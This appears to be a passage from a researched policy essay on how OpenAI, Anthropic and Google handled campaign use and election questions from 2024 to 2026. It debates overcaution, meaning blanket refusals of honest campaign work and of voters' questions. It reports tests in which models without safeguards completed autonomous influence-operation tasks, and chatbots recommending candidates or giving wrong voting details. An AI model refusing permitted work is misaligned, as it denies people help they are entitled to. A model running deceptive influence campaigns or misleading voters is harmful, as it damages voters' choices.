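Before OpenAI acted, the super PAC had ChatGPT removed from the bot and replaced with open-source technology. Spectrum News (2024) reports that the group's co-founder Matt Krisiloff, a former chief of staff to OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked Delphi for the change when The Washington Post asked about OpenAI's ban. The new version stayed online until late on 19 January 2024, when OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and Delphi took the bot down. OpenAI said the developer had "knowingly" broken its rules. Delphi said it had made a mistake, apologised, and banned political organisations from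 its own platform.

Open-source models offered a way around OpenAI's rule, but the suspension still stopped the bot, presumably because Delphi wanted its OpenAI account back for the rest of its business. A campaign that ran an open model on its own computers would not have had that reason to comply.

OpenAI had less success in Cheyenne, Wyoming, where a library worker named Victor Miller ran for mayor in 2024 on a promise to let a chatbot make the decisions. He had built the bot, VIC, as a custom version of ChatGPT, so the campaigning ban applied to it however the ban is read. The Washington Post's *Mayoral candidate vows to let VIC, an AI bot, run Wyoming's capital* (2024) reports that OpenAI learned of VIC from local news reports in June and closed it to the public, but Miller could still use it himself. When the Post asked why he still had access, OpenAI terminated his account. Miller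 opened another one, rebuilt the bot within hours, and had it answering voters' questions at a library the next day.

OpenAI had said it would watch for copies of VIC. But *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) found that the second bot was still working in late August, after Miller had lost the primary with 327 of 11,036 votes. OpenAI failed to find this copy even though its owner was giving interviews about it. Miller had planned to move to Meta's Llama 3, a model anyone can download, if OpenAI cut him off, but he did not need to.

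Journalists drew OpenAI's attention to the campaign tools in all three cases, in Indonesia, New Hampshire and Wyoming. Coda Story compared the first two and noted that OpenAI had acted against Dean.Bot only after the Post's report. These cases may make OpenAI's enforcement look worse than it was, because the public mostly hears about the cases that journalists find. OpenAI may have closed other campaign accounts quietly, but the figures it published after the US election did not include any such closures.

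OpenAI said much more about influence operations, and seems to have looked for them more actively. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published in May, describes five that the company had disrupted in three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by a commercial company in Israel. By October it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, according to its *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), though this total includes hackers as well as propagandists. Four of the networks had produced some election content, and only one, in Rwanda, dealt exclusively with an election.

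OpenAI judged the four networks' impact using the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6. It placed all four in Category 2, meaning they had limited ability to reach real people online. After the US vote, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that its models had helped influence operations about that election go viral or build lasting audiences.

There are some signs that OpenAI's actions made a difference. It stopped the Israeli company's activity on India's election less than 24 hours after the activity began. Another operation, which focused mainly on Azerbaijan, also commented on European politics. After OpenAI blocked its access in June, the social media accounts that OpenAI had linked to it stopped posting throughout the election periods in the EU, the UK and France.

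The small audiences are weaker evidence that enforcement worked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes a network that used ChatGPT to write articles for five fake news sites and comments for about a dozen social media accounts, some posing as progressives and others as conservatives. Most of the posts that OpenAI found got few or no likes, shares or comments. But the network had published them before OpenAI closed its accounts, so the ban cannot explain why people ignored them. The operators could produce text easily but were bad at getting people to read it. OpenAI's investigation also benefited from information that Microsoft had published a week earlier, which supports the accord's case for companies sharing what they find.

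OpenAI could assess only the operations it caught, and more skilful ones would have been harder to catch. It also acknowledged in May that it did not always know how people distributed what its models produced. Its conclusion about viral engagement is therefore best read as applying only to the operations it knew of. After OpenAI banned the people behind these operations, it also could not see what they did with other companies' models.

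Foreign operatives were still using ChatGPT in 2026. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had produced posts and cartoons about US tariffs and data centres, apparently to little effect. An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October got further. According to Ahmed, the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that legitimate outlets had published some of this material. That seems to go beyond Category 2, since the operatives reached the audiences of real publications instead of trying to build their own. OpenAI caught the operation only after some of the stories had been published.

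## Whether AI companies should refuse campaign work and election questions

Better enforcement would have helped only if the rules were worth enforcing. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic banned the use of their models for campaigning, for similar reasons, but by the 2026 midterms they disagreed about whether a ban was still justified. OpenAI still refuses to help campaigns produce messages in bulk, while Anthropic now permits most honest campaign work. Google again lets Gemini answer election questions.

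### OpenAI's case for waiting

OpenAI's formal policy still bans political campaigning outright, as Bernard pointed out, but the company now reads the ban more narrowly. Its help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT for memos, research, budgets and data analysis. It may also get help with speeches, talking points and slogans, as long as a person delivers them. It may not use OpenAI's products to create campaign messages at scale, decide which voters should get which message, or run a public chatbot. OpenAI also bans messages written for particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews them first.

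OpenAI's stated reason is to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that people are still working out norms for AI in politics. The company also refuses political advertising on its platform for this election cycle.

There is a good argument for refusing campaign work. Generative AI makes writing much cheaper, so a campaign that could once afford five versions of a letter can now write a different one to every voter. A candidate still has to give a speech and answer for it, which is a reason to treat speeches differently from 40,000 tailored emails. Human review doesn't restore much accountability if one employee approves hundreds of messages an hour. OpenAI can also lift its ban whenever it likes, but it would struggle to withdraw the tools once every campaign depended on them.

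OpenAI's ban on campaign work has no clear end. In January 2024, the ban was to last "until we know more" about persuasion. Researchers do now know more, but OpenAI now justifies the ban by saying the public needs time to adapt. No experiment could settle that, and OpenAI has not explained how anyone would tell that the public had adapted.

### Anthropic's case for banning only deception

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would end its blanket ban on 15 September. Users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The company still considered AI's risks to democracy serious, but it would prohibit only uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved "voter and campaign targeting".

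The free-expression argument for this change is strong. Political advocacy is among the most important kinds of speech, and the 2024 ban was so broad that almost anyone who wrote about politics could break it, so users had to trust Anthropic to enforce it fairly. A broad ban also favours candidates who can afford copywriters over a school board candidate who writes her leaflets after work.

Some critics go further and treat refusals as political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model in their bias tests. Bernard did not find it obvious that they should. His hesitation is reasonable, because a model that refuses everyone equally is unhelpful but not partisan. It would be biased if it helped one party's supporters and refused the other's.

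Anthropic's tests reflect how much its position has changed since 2024. *An update on our election safeguards*, published in April 2026, describes 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. "Creating campaign content" is among its examples of legitimate requests, so a model that followed the 2024 ban would have scored lower. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, or all but one.

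The models did less well in longer simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, responding appropriately about 90 to 94 percent of the time. Anthropic also tested whether models could run such an operation without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, each completed more than half the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. A company that permits campaign work has to distinguish it from deception, and Anthropic's models seem to do that almost perfectly when someone asks for a single piece of content, but less reliably when the deception emerges over many messages.

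Anthropic has since dropped the ban on targeting too. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the old rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" and reports that the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 no longer includes it. The old rule therefore still applied on election day, 3 November.

Anthropic still has some rules that could limit how a campaign targets voters. Users may not violate privacy law, infer people's political opinions from biometric data, or score individuals on their social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent. But a campaign with a lawfully obtained voter list could apparently ask Claude to write a different appeal to each person on it.

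The new policy is stricter about deception. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already banned this, but it gathered the scattered rules into one section that covers both political and commercial deception. Rijo noted that Anthropic can now also restrict an account when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous policy referred to Anthropic learning of one.

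### The fundraising email in 2026

The table shows how the two companies' current written rules would apply if the state legislative candidate's staff member from 2024 again asked an AI model to help her raise money. It also applies the rules to some more ambitious versions of her request.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic, since 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech asking for donations | Allowed | Allowed |
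| Write one fundraising email for the whole supporter list | Banned | Allowed if it is truthful and does not hide who sent it |
| Write versions for different groups of donors, with a person checking each | Banned | Allowed on the same conditions |
| Write and send messages to voters automatically | Banned | Allowed unless the messages conceal their artificial origin |
| Run a campaign chatbot that talks to voters | Banned | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI and does not mislead |

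Anthropic and OpenAI have almost reversed positions on the simple campaign email. In 2024 Anthropic banned it, while OpenAI's ban on campaigning probably did not apply to an ordinary ChatGPT user. OpenAI now applies its restrictions to all users and lists campaign emails as an example of prohibited content. Its rules have therefore probably become stricter for the staff member writing the email, even though OpenAI has narrowed its definition of campaigning.

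OpenAI's rule is also hard to apply. It permits "everyday writing", but OpenAI still has not said how many recipients make an email scaled. The staff member could ask ChatGPT for a speech, have the candidate deliver it at a dinner, and then paste the text into an email to 40,000 people. She would be violating the rule's intent, and perhaps its wording, but OpenAI would see only a request for a speech.

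Anthropic's rules are easier on honest users, but they do not specify when a candidate stops being the author of a message that Claude writes. Few people would call an email a concealed automated message if Claude drafts it and the candidate approves and signs it. But the campaign probably breaks the rule if Claude writes and sends 40,000 different emails under the candidate's name without mentioning AI.

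### What experiments show about persuasion

OpenAI originally worried about "personalized persuasion", and large experiments have made its effects much less uncertain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

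Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 points for models told to supply facts and evidence. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

Personalisation made surprisingly little difference. Giving models information about the participant's existing views, or training them on personal data such as age and party affiliation, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. This is evidence against the specific fear behind OpenAI's 2024 ban, and it weakens the case for treating segmented emails as especially dangerous. But campaigns also use data to decide whom to contact, which these experiments did not test.

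A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people discussed UK policy issues by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues themselves, done paid research in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

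The AI's advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. The debaters took roughly 95 seconds per reply and wrote about 54 words, while the AI began almost instantly and averaged 294. Eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

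Most of these results concern opinions that people reported right after a chat, not how they voted. But Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to give real money to Save the Children, and found it more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues found that conversations with AI could also shift people's preferences between candidates.

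The evidence supports OpenAI's caution about one-to-one chat. A campaign chatbot could talk with each voter and be more persuasive than a champion debater. Even an AI limited to human speed would match the coached debaters, and a campaign could run thousands of copies at once.

The case for restricting mass emails is weaker. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and the difference was 52 percent for its successor, GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the written messages still shifted opinions by about seven points, which is a lot. But the researchers paid participants, and most recipients of a fundraising email have no such reason to read to the end. The comparison was also between two uses of AI, so it does not measure how much a campaign would gain by replacing its human copywriter. On present evidence,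 it would be reasonable to restrict campaign chatbots and allow the emails, though neither company's rules quite do this.

Persuasion is not a harm in itself, and voters might benefit from hearing more facts. However, the methods that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments also made them less accurate, which is a problem for Anthropic's approach. Anthropic bans false information in politics, but an honest campaign could ask for the most persuasive case for its candidate and get false claims that nobody there had intended or noticed. Under Anthropic's disclosure rule, voters would know they were talking to AI, but this would not help them spot the errors.

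OpenAI also has a problem, because a campaign turned away by the company could get much of the same persuasive power from a model it ran itself. Rivals that obeyed OpenAI's rule would then be at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

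### The dispute over harm in 2024

People who think the restrictions were excessive can also point out that AI did little visible damage in 2024. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from that year. They found no intent to deceive in about half of them, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. They concluded that political misinformation was not primarily an AI problem.

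The Brennan Center replied that deepfakes should not be judged by whether they changed an election's outcome. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire supports this view. It did not decide the primary, but anyone who stayed home because of it lost their vote. Deepfakes can also humiliate a candidate or make voters doubt genuine recordings without changing who wins.

Both arguments have some merit because they address different questions. Kapoor and Narayanan asked what AI added to deception people could already carry out, while the Brennan Center asked what harm voters and candidates might suffer. Neither argument gives much reason to ban honest campaign emails. Seventy-eight deepfakes are a reasonable sample for judging the Munich accord, which was about deception, but they provide very little evidence about the effects of mass-produced advocacy.

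The dispute suggests looking for remedies that make deception harder without refusing the whole subject. OpenAI adopted one in October 2026. When someone asks for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, its image generator now produces a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic photograph. A satirist can still depict ballots in the rubbish, but the picture would be harder to pass off as evidence. The change targets the kind of fake that image generators most readily produced in early 2024.

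### Refusing to answer voters

Refusing a voter raises different issues from refusing a campaign, because the voter usually wants information for herself and isn't trying to influence others. Bernard found that by June 2026, Gemini and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, were responding to election queries, while Google's default search page still omitted AI-written answers about elections. Google had dropped its restriction where people chose to use a chatbot but kept it where they might not have asked for AI.

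The best argument for refusing applies to questions about how to vote. Someone who is given the wrong deadline can lose their vote and may not discover the mistake in time, and an election office can usually give them the right answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14 percent of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

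Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The objection is fair in principle, since the banner that sends voters to TurboVote appears in Anthropic's own app, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's tests might not have caught the problem. In April it had asked its models more than 600 questions about the midterms, and it reported that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of them, respectively. This check is useful because a model that doesn't search may rely on old training data. But a model can also search, find an outdated page and repeat it, and Anthropic's figures measured only whether the models searched.

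OpenAI has tried a middle course between refusing election questions and having ChatGPT answer them unaided. In 2024 it referred voters to CanIVote.org, but by 20 October 2026 it had built data from Democracy Works into ChatGPT, covering registration, deadlines and polling places, with links to official sources. It also arranged for live vote counts from the Associated Press. Claude's banner uses the same nonprofit's service, but the model still gives its own answer beside it, so the banner doesn't protect voters who ignore it. The October test cannot show how much OpenAI's approach helped, because the data may not have been available for all of the test. Even so, an error rate of one in ten is too high for questions about polling places or deadlines. Until chatbots do much better, they should take such answers directly from an official or checked source, or give the voter a link to it.

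That reasoning doesn't extend to all election questions. No election office will explain how two candidates differ on housing, and a chatbot that refuses may send the voter to a worse source. Some voters want this kind of help, but it is easy to exaggerate how many. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* cites a Rainey Center poll in which about one in five voters said they had used AI, or might use it, to learn about politics or make voting decisions. Sixty-two percent named false or misleading content as their greatest concern about AI in politics.

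Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations during one week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations in Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting. Only about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002 percent broke Anthropic's election rules. The last figure is uncertain because it amounts to about five conversations in a sample of that size and depends on Anthropic's ability to recognise violations. Still, blocking every election question would have turned away some 250 conversations for each one that broke the rules.

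Requests for voting advice are the hardest to handle because chatbots can be persuasive. McQue reported that some chatbots were recommending candidates. A chatbot that does this for millions of people could influence a close race even if no campaign asked it to. Explaining how the candidates differ without recommending one seems a sensible compromise, and most users appear to want the explanation anyway.

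But voters seek advice more in some contests than in others. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of US conversations on election day were about elections or voting, and that most people wanted information. In judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters often have few other sources of information in these contests, so a refusal hurts them more, and they are also less likely to notice a chatbot's mistakes.
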